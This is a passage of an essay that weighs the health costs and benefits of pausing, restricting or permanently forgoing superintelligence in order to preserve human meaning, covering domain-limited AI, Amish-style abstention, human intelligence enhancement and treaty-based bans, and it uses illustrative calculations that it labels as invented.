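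Suppose neither man had done this, and the rules allowed AI to do medicine but not mathematics. An AI designing the first scanner would need Radon's result. It could wait for a human to find it, while patients went without scans. It could work out the result and publish it, which would break the rules. Or it could keep the result secret, like the alien in Lederman's penicillin example. A human could then still be the first to publish, but doctors would have to rely on a scanner whose theory nobody had checked.

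It would be reasonable to make an exception for any mathematics that a treatment needs, and this would leave much of mathematics untouched. But the exception would probably grow over time, because people often can't tell in advance which mathematics a treatment will need. G. H. Hardy, one of the leading number theorists of the last century, was proud that his subject had no practical use, but banks now depend on it for encryption.

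Mathematics is one of the easier fields to reserve for people. Much of pure mathematics, like history and philosophy, could stay mostly closed to AI with little harm to patients. Biology and chemistry could not be reserved if AI is to cure most diseases, because that would require understanding most of human biology and a lot of chemistry. A rule that let AI work on medicine would therefore give biologists hardly any protection.

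### How much of the health gain would survive?

In the chapter on Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests that we "may lose surprisingly little" by sticking to AI tools. He accepts that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this a real cost. The evidence so far for what limited AI can do in medicine is encouraging but modest.

The best evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial measured detection, and the extra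 detection probably has only a small effect on length of life. Deaths from all cancers reduce life expectancy in China by about 2.7 years. If breast cancer accounted for as much as a fifth of that loss among women, and finding 9% more cancers prevented 9% of breast cancer deaths, the average woman would gain about 18 days.

The trial also suggests that reserving a role for people may not preserve the amount of work they do in it. In the interim results, radiologists with AI support had 44% less reading to do. They remained in charge of the diagnosis, but the hospitals needed fewer hours of their work.

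The most advanced example in treatment is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that its Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, had started on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Rentosertib shows that researchers can find a promising drug without superintelligence, though they won't know for some time how much this one helps.

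Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. That would let them do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Google, which sells AI, ran the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. But the growing backlogs are plausible, because AI can suggest a drug in minutes, while testing it in patients still takes years.

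A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the kind of restriction matters. Suppose that human researchers alone would need 100 years to defeat ageing, with 20 years for trials that nobody can speed up, 10 for new mathematics and 70 for everything else, and no overlap between these stages.

- A superintelligence that did everything except the trials 100 times faster would finish in about 21 years.
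- The same superintelligence, with mathematics reserved for humans, would finish in about 31.
- Tools that made researchers a fifth more productive would bring the total down only to about 87 years.

At today's rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 million people, about 8% of those now alive, would die during the ten-year delay from reserving mathematics. Most of the others would live to benefit, so roughly nine tenths of the gain would remain. With the weaker tools, most people now alive would die before the treatment came. Aguirre's claim that almost everyone will still benefit if humanity waits for a safe superintelligence is roughly true for a ten-year wait but false for an 87-year one.

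The tools allowed under a restriction would improve beyond their 2026 level, and better ones might add much more than a fifth. Still, the choice of restriction matters a great deal. Keeping a superintelligence out of mathematics could preserve most of the health gain. A ceiling near present ability would preserve many improvements in diagnosis and treatment, but there is little evidence yet that it would allow the defeat of ageing, which would provide most of the extra years.

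### Achievement behind a fence

Unlike a golfer getting the ball into the hole, a mathematician in a field reserved for humans finds out something that nobody knew, and others can build on it. Her proof also still counts as an achievement on Bradford's account. This is a good reply to critics who might say that she is only playing one of Suits's games, since society chose to put an obstacle in her way by banning AI from the field.

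The reply works for discovery but not for being needed, because the rule creates the need, as in Suits's Utopia. The rule does little harm if the theorem is about knots, since few people are waiting for it. But if the theorem would make a scanner possible, many people are waiting, and they would be right to resent the rule. In other domains too, reserving work for humans does little harm when nobody urgently needs it, but such work was never much of a vocation in Conti's sense.

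Restriction is therefore a better fit for someone who mainly values finding things out than for someone who mainly values being useful. Conti cares about both, so a protected department of mathematics would probably give him about half of what he wanted.

### Who would enforce it?

A restriction meant to protect meaning would be harder to enforce than a safety measure because it would have to last as long as people wanted the protection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping anyone from building superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

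Aguirre answers that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could verify limits through the supply chain and build some of those limits into the chips. But developers keep learning to do more with less computation, so a cap on computation would have to keep falling to have the same effect. According to Faisal's report on Kaplan's reply, another Anthropic co-founder has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

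Another problem, Larsen and colleagues explain, is that unused methods pile up if a limit holds back the training of stronger models but not research into better training methods. If someone then steals those methods, or a government relaxes the rule, AI could very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. This would be a bad way for a restriction to end for people who value meaning, because a field that had stayed human for 50 years might be lost to AI in a few months. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into better training methods as well, and they think a slowdown can be worthwhile even if it is temporary.

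Chips can't enforce a rule limiting AI to certain domains, because they do the same arithmetic whether a system is proving a theorem or modelling a protein. Someone would have to control what people ask the system to do. An obedient superintelligence could handle much of this by refusing to prove theorems for anyone, and it would be much harder to fool than a journal editor. But the rule would also fail if someone built a second system without it, so somebody would have to prevent that worldwide and permanently.

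Reserving a field for humans may not require perfect enforcement. Cycling has survived widespread doping, and chess continues although players sometimes cheat with engines. Mathematicians could agree to disclose any help from AI and refuse prizes to those who hid it. But cyclists can still compete in the next race after someone cheats to win one, whereas if a mathematician secretly uses AI to prove a great conjecture, everyone else loses the chance to prove it first, even if her colleagues later find out and take back the prize.

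### Communities that abstain

Voluntary abstention would not need a worldwide enforcer. The usual example is the Amish, whose local congregations decide which technologies members may use, and who join by baptism when they are old enough to choose. An Amish carpenter really is useful to his neighbours, because they too have given up many of the alternatives. The adults among them have agreed to this, unlike the family in Suits's Utopia who have to wait for a hand-built house.

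A community of this kind could protect its members' reason to make an effort and much of their usefulness to one another, though it would do less for discovery. Mathematicians who promised never to read AI proofs could have the pleasure and difficulty of working everything out for themselves, but they would be rediscovering results, and some would mind that very much.

A community can abstain from superintelligence and still use the cures it produces. The Amish use hospitals, and the Clinic for Special Children in Pennsylvania, founded in 1989, uses modern genetics to find the causes of inherited diseases in Amish and Mennonite children and treats them. The Amish way of life preserves work for carpenters and farmers while outsiders develop the medicine, but it doesn't preserve work for surgeons. Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, so the surgeons who operate on Amish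 patients almost always come from outside the community. In a world with superintelligence, those patients might well prefer an AI surgeon to a human one.

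## Enhancing humans instead

An Amish patient might choose an AI surgeon because no human surgeon would be as good. Enhancement would address this by making human surgeons better. If people became able enough, they could find the cures and make the discoveries themselves, and there would be no achievement gap. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on their book's website, that many more very smart people might advance science and medicine so quickly that humanity would have much less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. They are worried about extinction, but their argument should appeal even more to someone who wants humans to make the discoveries.

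Enhancement alone can't give people back their vocations. A surgeon who doubles her skill but is still worse than freely available software has no more of a vocation than before. For enhancement to work, people would have to become more able while superintelligence stayed unbuilt, or at least out of their fields.

### How people might become more able

Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, compares the main routes. He says he made up the numbers in his opening table of estimates, so his reasons are more useful than his figures. He wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205 on the usual scale (average 100, standard deviation 15). He estimates that one person in a trillion is this able, and only about 120 billion people have ever lived.

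He expects to get there by changing the genes a baby starts with. Researchers have found many genetic variants associated with slightly higher intelligence, and they add up the variants' effects to give each genome a polygenic score. The score he cites explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which means it correlates with IQ at about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. He calculates that a child whose genome was built to score ten standard deviations above average would have an IQ at least 3.3 standard deviations above average, or about 50 points. This assumes that the effects keep adding up in combinations no living person has. The main obstacle is epigenetic. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that help control which genes are active, and nobody fully understands how to give a laboratory-grown cell the marks it needs to develop into a healthy baby.

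Parents can already choose among embryos, but the gains are much smaller. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the American company's model predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, but the highest would be only about 7.2 points above an average one. Nucleus tested the model on data from about 40,000 siblings, not on children born after selection. In September, an American advertising watchdog concluded that the company had not shown it could identify the embryo that would grow up to have the highest IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* (2026) reports that Nucleus charges about $40,000 for screening and IVF together, and that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers such screening unproven and says clinics should not use it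 for now.

Even seven IQ points would matter if everyone gained them. The share of people with an IQ above 145 would more than quadruple, from about 0.13% to 0.59%. If research depended entirely on such people, this would make up for about 26 years of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. But nearly all parents would have to use IVF. At Nucleus's price, that would cost more than five trillion dollars a year for about 130 million births.

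Editing could achieve more than selection because it isn't limited to variants the parents carry. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported modifying early human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, explains that this avoided the large chromosome damage common with older CRISPR methods. But the team found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and embryos in which only some cells carried the edit. According to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, the team edited the genes PCSK9 and HBG, which affect cholesterol and haemoglobin. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of variants, and an executive at the embryo-testing company Herasight told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a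 few years away".

Egli says in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that his study should discourage inappropriate clinical use because it shows the risks so clearly. Other scientists fear it will encourage such use, and Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes their concern that the United States is becoming more accepting of editing embryos for enhancement.

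Methods that work on adults would be quicker, since they don't require waiting for a baby to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks editing adult brain cells could add two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults. He doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative thinking, since nobody knows how to write software that would be useful to neurons. He has more hope for wires between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains. In 2024, he estimated that existing implants had fewer than 10,000 connections, and that rewiring a single brain would probably take more than a million to have a major effect. Electrodes at the time also killed more neurons than they recorded.

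The last main route is brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Benson-Tilsen says that thinking depends on the slower processes in neurons, those lasting more than about five seconds, and that scientists know little about them. He also fears that partial success could be a dangerous advance in AI. Complete success would be a problem too for someone worried about meaning, because a simulated mathematician who worked a thousand times faster than her colleagues would leave them in much the same position as a superintelligence would.

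### Would it still be an achievement?

Bradford requires an achievement to be difficult, so greater ability could make the same result count for less. This isn't much of a worry with moderate enhancement. Another 50 points would give an average child an IQ of 150, which roughly one person in 2,000 already has, and some of those people find cancer research very hard.

Radical enhancement might make today's problems easy. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing Nicholas Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement*, answers that people too brilliant to be challenged by our problems would presumably find harder ones. That fits the evidence that research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries. But harder problems aren't always more important. Once enhanced people had cured every disease, they might spend their lives on questions that nobody urgently needed answered.

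In *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, Danaher responds to the worry about effort by arguing that if effort always made a life more meaningful, Bill Gates could improve his by losing all his money, earning it back and then giving it to charity, instead of just giving away what he has. Danaher finds this absurd and concludes that meaning must come mainly from a person's attitudes and what those attitudes are directed at. Bradford could accept this, since she never claimed that only difficulty mattered. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who would ban AI from medicine so that people can find cures themselves. Such a ban looks a lot like making Gates earn his fortune twice, and it would also harm patients.

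It also matters where the ability comes from. A child whose parents chose her embryo did nothing to earn her talent, but Gauss did nothing to earn his either. A brain implant that does the thinking is different. Agar imagines a chip with the power of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second. A player with the chip could meet Deep Blue on equal terms but, unlike Kasparov, would not have spent years developing her talent. The critic replies that there might still be room for human ingenuity unless the chip contained every possible game. That may be true, but the more of the game the chip works out, the less the player achieves, and at some point there is an achievement gap between her and the chip.

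Danaher's paper is mainly about hyperagency, a state in which people can control virtually everything about themselves, including their beliefs, desires and moods. The same range of drugs might include one that let a mathematician persist with a proof for ten years and one that stopped her caring about it. The philosopher David Owens imagines a man with groundless fears about his partner's fidelity visiting a "Pharmacy of the Future". One drug would make him trust her, another would make him stop minding, and a third would make him prefer casual affairs. Owens thinks the man would have nothing fixed to base his choice on, because so much about him could be changed. Danaher replies that a man who came in wanting to save his relationship would ignore the third drug, and that some things are good whatever anyone desires.

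Danaher answers three other objections in the same paper. Saskia Nagel fears that so many options would leave people paralysed, regretful and guilty. Danaher cites a 2010 review of 50 studies that found a negligible average effect from having more choices, though the results varied considerably. Michael Hauskeller thinks people who always expect something better will stop appreciating what they have, and Danaher admits that both of them are guessing about psychology. The third objection, adapted from Thomas Nagel, is that people who could easily change their goals would come to find all of them absurd. Danaher doubts this too, because people devoted to a project might never seriously consider taking a drug that would change it.

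He takes the point about guilt more seriously. If a drug made pilots less likely to crash, people might reasonably blame a pilot who refused it. They could also blame a surgeon who refused enhancement, so she might have little real choice about it, even if she wanted to work with the abilities she was born with.

Danaher concludes that these are weak reasons to reject enhancement, and that it could even make lives more meaningful. He draws on Aaron Smuts, who holds that the meaning of a life depends on how much good it causes. Weakness of will and limited ability keep people from doing good, and enhancement could reduce both. Smuts's theory also explains why Conti's surgeon would lose so much if a machine did all the healing. An enhanced surgeon in a world without such machines would do more good than surgeons do now. But if all the patients went to her, her unenhanced colleagues would do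 less good.

### The cyborg utopia

Danaher was more doubtful about enhancement by the time he wrote *Automation and Utopia*. He thinks a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with technology to keep up with it, might reverse the trend towards human obsolescence outside work. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he distinguishes between improving the abilities people already have and exploring new ones. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours. It gives him a new way to experience the world, though it doesn't help him compete with a machine, and Danaher finds this much more exciting than a better memory. Danaher is also drawn to the idea of cyborgs exploring space, now that people have explored most of the Earth. This would give someone who envies Amundsen some new chances to be first.

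Danaher dislikes the idea of upgrading people so they can compete with machines for jobs. Workers would have to compete for the right implants as well as the right education, and perhaps only an elite could get the implants. In the near term, he expects upgrades more like exoskeletons for warehouse workers, whose jobs are already among the least pleasant. He also recalls that philosophers spent years debating enhancement drugs that turned out to bring only minor improvements. He rejects the cyborg utopia partly because it would keep people in paid work, with all its injustices, and he would rather they had a basic income and were free to do other things.

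Conti would probably see this last point as an advantage. He wants people to keep doing work that others need, whereas Danaher thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. Danaher's complaint about competition is more damaging, because it does not depend on disliking work. If one surgeon gets an implant, the others may need one to keep their patients, even if they don't want it.

### How much enhancement is too much?

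Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) lists Agar's examples of present human limits: Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt and Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Genetic modification that made someone as good as today's elite athletes would stay within these limits, so it would be moderate.

Agar grants that radical enhancement would be useful. Scientists with vastly greater abilities would make rapid progress and cure cancer and heart disease. But he thinks people value activities for more than their results, and that they could no longer get the same value from activities done at superhuman levels.

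Danaher explains why in a 2014 blog post, *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement*. A person veridically engages with an activity when she can imagine fairly accurately what it is like to do it. Agar thinks we understand other people by simulating their thoughts in our own minds, which works with Kasparov but not with Deep Blue. An amateur can learn from Kasparov's notes on a game, and Kasparov was presumably once about as good as that amateur. But nobody can imagine evaluating 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did. Agar makes a similar argument about running. Haile Gebrselassie's time of 2:03:59 in the 2008 Berlin marathon made people wonder whether anyone would ever run a marathon in under two hours. If tiny robots in the blood let runners sprint for 15 minutes without tiring, the marathon would no longer be a challenge, and Agar thinks we would care less about the much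 longer race that replaced it.

In science, the loss would extend to people who had refused enhancement. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises Agar's argument that unenhanced scientists would accept the authority of the enhanced without understanding their conclusions. According to Agar, the unenhanced would barely grasp the answers to questions about humanity's origins and place in the universe, and their own research would suffer.

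This is the meaning-centred objection again, applied to enhanced people instead of a machine. Agar's unenhanced scientists would be in the position Lederman dreads, hardly better off than if a superintelligence had overtaken them. Anyone who rejects superintelligence because of such losses has to explain why it would be acceptable for a few thousand brilliant people to cause them.

Part of an answer is that the discoverers would at least be human, so Conti would still have astrophysicists to admire. Conti also wanted people to be able to imitate them, which is more doubtful.

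Agar has two further arguments that are less about work. Radically enhanced people might find their earlier lives and attachments boring, so that in an important sense the old self would not survive. They might also acquire a higher moral status than ordinary people, so that rescuers at a fire would have to save them first. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that morally wiser beings might well treat us better than we treat animals.

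### Replies to Agar

Danaher objects that Agar explains what people happen to find interesting without showing that they are right to value it. He also has no trouble imagining the superhuman marathon, since he knows what it is like to sprint and to run for a long time, and only has to combine the two. But he thinks Agar is right about computer chess.

Engagement also comes in degrees, as Agar accepts. Hardly anyone can follow the two thousand pages of Klainerman's work on black holes, and most people have never understood quantum mechanics. For them, radically enhanced physicists would be a smaller change than Agar suggests. The few academics who can just about keep up with the best in their field have the most to lose.

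Brennan proposes reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate steps. Each generation would be a little more able than its parents, and changes made before birth or in infancy would count as part of a person's starting point. Nobody would live through a radical change, and parents could mostly still understand what their children were doing. Brennan admits that this will disappoint enthusiasts, because people alive now would gain little from it. If each generation added seven IQ points and the gains accumulated, reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take about fifteen generations, or some 400 years. People who refused a few steps would also fall behind, so the method protects people only if nearly everyone takes part.

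In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar answers that people can also reasonably reject a gradual change, such as dementia. The comparison is poor because every stage of dementia makes a person worse off, while each of Brennan's steps is supposed to be welcome when it comes. Agar concedes that children born into a posthuman society would not be worse off. But he thinks parents may still prefer children who can share their way of life, including the novels of Jane Austen, over children who would find them primitive.

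Blackford also favours going slowly, although he has some sympathy for radical enhancement. He argues that people must make this choice using their current values. Those values usually leave some room for change, as when someone becomes a parent knowing that it will alter what she cares about. But radical enhancement is so far from anything people have experienced that this room may not be enough.

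### Waiting for the children to grow up

A baby born from an embryo selected today will need about 20 years to reach adulthood. At the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.24 billion people will die in that time. Few people do original research at 20, and another ten years of training would bring the total to about 1.86 billion. Editing embryos instead would add however long it takes to make editing safe.

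Many of these deaths would happen whether humanity chose enhancement or superintelligence, so only the additional deaths result from choosing enhancement. In the invented case used earlier, defeating ageing would take 80 years of ordinary research and 20 of trials, but only about 21 years with a superintelligence. About 1.3 billion people would die in those 21 years. If ordinary researchers instead worked for 30 years, until enhanced ones could take over at four times the speed, the remaining research would take another 12 or 13 years. After 20 years of trials, ageing would be defeated about 63 years from the start, with nearly 3.9 billion deaths. That is far better than taking a hundred years, but 2.6 billion more people would have died than with superintelligence.

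Enhanced adults could start work sooner than enhanced children, but the methods for adults are more speculative or are expected to achieve less. Enhanced children might also not want to do the work their parents hoped they would do. For example, a child might prefer playing the violin to researching cancer. As Benson-Tilsen acknowledges, children also can't consent to the genes that others choose for them.

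### Preparing for superintelligence

The best-known supporters of enhancement in this debate want it to help people build superintelligence safely, not to replace superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI with the goals its makers intended. They think such people, unlike today's researchers, might be able to tell when they really had a solution. Humans also have the advantage of already sharing basic human motives. Benson-Tilsen has the same purpose, and chose his target of seven standard deviations because he thinks people alive today can't work out how to create advanced AI safely.

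Yudkowsky and Soares say the enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the race to build superintelligence would have to stop first. They are unsure whether the plan would work and want humanity to try other plans as well. They accept that a group of exceptionally able people might seize power. To reduce that risk, they suggest enhancing people slowly, choosing visibly altruistic ones and putting them in well-designed institutions. Agar would accept posthuman children if they were the only way to avoid an apocalypse, and this exception to his limits on enhancement might cover the plan.

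For someone who objects to superintelligence on grounds of meaning, the plan would allow some remarkable human achievements for a few decades. If it succeeded, humanity would then build superintelligence, and even enhanced humans would no longer lead scientific research. To prevent this, they would have to choose not to build it, even though they would find it easier to build than we do. They might also see less reason to hold back, because by then they may no longer share the values that led people to choose enhancement.

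## Giving it up for ever or only for a time

A permanent ban and a pause until enhanced children grow up would have the same effect during the wait, since nobody would build superintelligence under either. The policies differ only when the wait ends, because a pause then lets people reconsider, whereas a ban means an earlier generation has decided for them. An objector who wants a permanent ban needs a reason that will still hold then.

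### How long the loss would last

People who are relaxed about automation often point out that family, sport, religion and politics also give life meaning. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that people find meaning in jobs partly because jobs take up so much of their lives, and that people who grew up without jobs would care about other things. Scripter accepts this but thinks it offers little comfort to people who have already built their lives around work.

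In a society organised around jobs, someone who loses one tends to lose status and routine as well. Scripter also thinks that much of the meaning in a life is "thick", meaning that it comes from commitments and an identity formed over many years. A designer who loses her job to AI may agree that music is a fine thing to live for but still lack the training or desire to play it. He calls this the accessibility problem, and a basic income could pay her bills without solving it.

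He distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in a life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a few years, a driver who loved life on the road would suffer both, because he would have no time to prepare and couldn't recover by driving for another firm.

Both definitions describe losing something a person already has, so neither would apply to a child born after the last trucker retired. Scripter limits his argument to the transition, before a settled society without work emerges, and he is sympathetic to proposals to slow AI down. If hospitals brought in AI surgeons only as fast as human ones retired, over about 40 years, no surgeon would lose the vocation she had trained for. A pause that ended suddenly might not help, because surgeons who trained during it would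 lose their vocation instead of today's surgeons. His argument therefore best supports a slow introduction with long notice. He quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that even the next generation will adapt "seamlessly", but a transition lasting two generations would still be temporary.

Lederman also expects the grief to pass, and compares it to grief over the loss of the dialects around his in-laws' village in the Italian Alps. Every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures had its own name, but young people now drive up and never learn the names. The old people grieve for that world but don't want to return to it, because they couldn't be sure of a meal then. He thinks his own grief over work is similar, and that children raised in the new world will know how to live there. In the comments he said he wanted to show that dread of even the best outcome is personal grief,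 not a well-founded belief that such a world would be worse. A reader, Jason Polak, was not persuaded and called that world "a dreadful dystopia".

Superintelligence would complicate the comparison with a dialect, which dies with its speakers. If medicine stopped ageing, the grieving generation would live on for centuries among descendants who didn't share its grief. They would have far longer to adapt, but Lederman is not sure that he could: "Intellectual argument, however strong, is weak against the habits of years." His fear that people won't understand the great projects of the future would also apply to later generations. His grandchildren might understand those projects no better than he would, but be used to not understanding them.

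### Adapting, or no longer noticing

Lederman reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. They would have been wrong, but people who gave up hunting took up farming, and others needed their crops. History has many examples of people changing from one kind of needed work to another, but none of a whole society living without such work.

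If people raised in a post-instrumental world say they are happy, they may have found other things that are just as good, or they may have stopped wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the second an adaptive preference. Jon Elster, from whom Conti took the idea of by-products, explained it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But people today may have adapted their preferences too. Scripter notes that the philosopher Michael Cholbi regards the desire for work as an adaptive preference. People have had to work, and may have learned to value it for that reason.

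The old villagers are better witnesses because they have lived both ways. But they are comparing whole ways of life, including how much there was to eat, so they can prefer the present and still be right that something has been lost.

How long the loss lasts therefore depends on what one thinks meaning is. If meaning comes from identities that people have already formed, the loss ends when nobody's identity depends on doing work that is needed. But on Bradford's account, achievements are good whether or not anyone would miss them. A happy generation with fewer achievements would still have less of that good, and its artificial projects might not make up the difference. Only someone who believes in such a lasting loss has much reason to consider a permanent ban.

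### Keeping the choice open

Even a lasting loss of meaning or achievement wouldn't by itself justify giving up superintelligence for ever, because people can keep renewing a pause. If they renew it at every review, nobody ever builds superintelligence, just as if an earlier generation had forgone it. But they can also change their minds, so a pause is at least as good as giving it up for ever, provided that later people use this freedom well. Aguirre uses similar reasoning against haste in Keep The Future Human, where he describes an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", since those who wait can still build later. The same reasoning counts equally against deciding never to build.

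An example with invented numbers shows what the freedom might be worth. In this example, the future has two periods, the next 50 years and everything after, and a world that never builds superintelligence has a value of zero. Nobody knows today whether life with superintelligence would be better or worse overall, counting health, meaning and everything else. The example gives a 40% chance that it would be better, by 100, and a 60% chance that it would be worse, by 150.

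- Building now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 150 = −50.
- Forgoing is worth 0.
- A pause lets people gather evidence for 50 years. If the evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and they build only when it is favourable, the pause is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 150 = 14.

An objector with these beliefs is right to oppose building superintelligence now, but would do better to pause than to give it up for ever. The deaths during the 50 years count against waiting, but they would happen under either policy, so they give no reason to prefer giving it up to pausing.

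A pause is worth more than forgoing only if the evidence it produces is fairly good. If the evidence is right with probability *r*, following it is worth 130*r* − 90, which is above zero only when *r* is more than about 69%. If the evidence is weaker than that, even a favourable result would not justify building, so people would keep the ban. Evidence about meaning might well be that weak. Researchers could watch a town where machines did all the necessary work and still not know whether its happy residents had adapted or had stopped noticing what they lacked.

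Bostrom reaches a similar result about safety. In his model, people do better by letting test results decide when to launch than by choosing without them. He adds that this works only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### When a permanent decision would be better

People might later build superintelligence for bad reasons, such as rivalry between countries. In the example, building it whatever the evidence shows is worth −50. If the chance that they do this is *e*, the pause is worth 14 − 64*e*, and forgoing superintelligence for ever is better when *e* is more than about 22%.

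The risk also grows with time, because each refusal lasts only until the next review and people need to approve superintelligence only once. If they reviewed the decision every ten years, with a 5% chance each time of approving it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would be 23% after 50 years and 92% after 500. Requiring two approvals in a row would reduce the 500-year figure to about 11% if the mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since whatever misled people at one review could easily mislead them at the next.

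A permanent ban can also fail, because later generations can rebuild dismantled chip factories and amend the constitutions that contain the ban. If the ban had a 10% chance of ending in a bad launch, forgoing would be worth −5, and *e* would have to exceed about 30% for forgoing to be the better choice.

A permanent ban also seems to have little advantage over a pause in most situations. Countries that can build superintelligence in secret can break a permanent ban about as easily as a pause, and an international body that can stop all of them can also keep a pause going. Permanence mainly helps when that body can control everyone else but might give in to temptation itself.

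Later people might also choose to build superintelligence because they care less about being needed than the objector does. She can call that a mistake only if she trusts her own values over those of people with more experience of advanced AI. She could be right, since people who have relied on machines from childhood may be poor judges of what it is like to be needed. But she can't make her case from their inexperience alone, because she has no experience of living in their world.

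One benefit of a permanent ban is that it would help people plan their careers. A student starting out in physics could expect to have useful work for life, whereas a pause that might end in ten years would give her little reason to begin. A rule that nobody could lift the ban without 40 years' notice would give her nearly the same assurance. But at today's rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during the notice period, after humanity had decided that it wanted superintelligence, and many of them might otherwise have lived.

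### Building may be hard to undo

The example so far has treated a mistaken launch as final, but an obedient superintelligence would shut down if people told it to. Perhaps they could try living with it for 50 years and then go back. By then, though, hospitals might have trained no surgeons for decades, and millions of patients might depend on treatments that only the machine could provide. It could teach people surgery before it shut down, but it couldn't give anyone another chance to be the first to discover something it had already published.

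If people could undo a mistake at a total loss of 30 instead of 150, building superintelligence now would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 22, which is better than forgoing it. A pause with the same evidence as before would be worth about 28, before subtracting anything for those who died during it. Someone who mainly fears the loss of vocations, which people could partly rebuild, therefore has less reason to rule out a trial than someone who fears the end of human discovery.

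### What people are asking for

Most of the proposals leave the choice open. In *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, Conti asks for a pause, but he also writes that the world he dreads may come "unless we consciously stop it", which could mean something longer. Aguirre wants humanity to avoid replacing itself with machines "at least for a while", and would accept superintelligence once people could guarantee that it was safe and beneficial.

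*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the proposal closest to a permanent ban. The treaty would have "unlimited duration". Its members would review it every three years but could change its basic purposes only if none objected. If there were 100 members, each with an independent 2% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 13%. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

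Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares expect what If Anyone Builds It calls "the transition to superintelligence". In their notes on the treaty, they point out that agreements of unlimited duration don't always last, and give the example of a 1987 missile treaty that the United States left in 2019. They leave any plan for resuming AI development to separate negotiations, because agreeing on a plan would be harder than agreeing to stop. Under the amendment rule, a single country that shared Conti's worries could keep the ban in force after engineers had solved the safety problem, so the treaty might last much longer than its supporters want.

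### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom fears that a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the launch date arrived, people might think "not today". He compares them to a swimmer who resolves to go in and then balks at the cold water. The pause could become permanent even without weakness of will, if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades. By the time they were old, others with the same reason to wait would have replaced them.

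A pause could become permanent, or somebody could eventually decide to build superintelligence. Which is more likely depends on how many people can make that decision. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several developers could build superintelligence. He worries more about delay when a dominant country or an international body controls the timing. An objector who wants superintelligence never to arrive should therefore find a well-enforced pause more reassuring than it first appears.

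She has as much reason as anyone to worry about other dangers he lists. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces, and the controls needed for strict enforcement could make society more totalitarian. He also shares Larsen and colleagues' fear that AI could jump ahead suddenly when a limit ends, which would be a far worse blow to meaning than steady progress.

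Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development, when researchers can test the system they are about to launch. The leading company might use its lead to pause until a competitor caught up. He estimates that such leads now last only a few months, which might be long enough for some useful safety tests but not for a surgeon to find another vocation.

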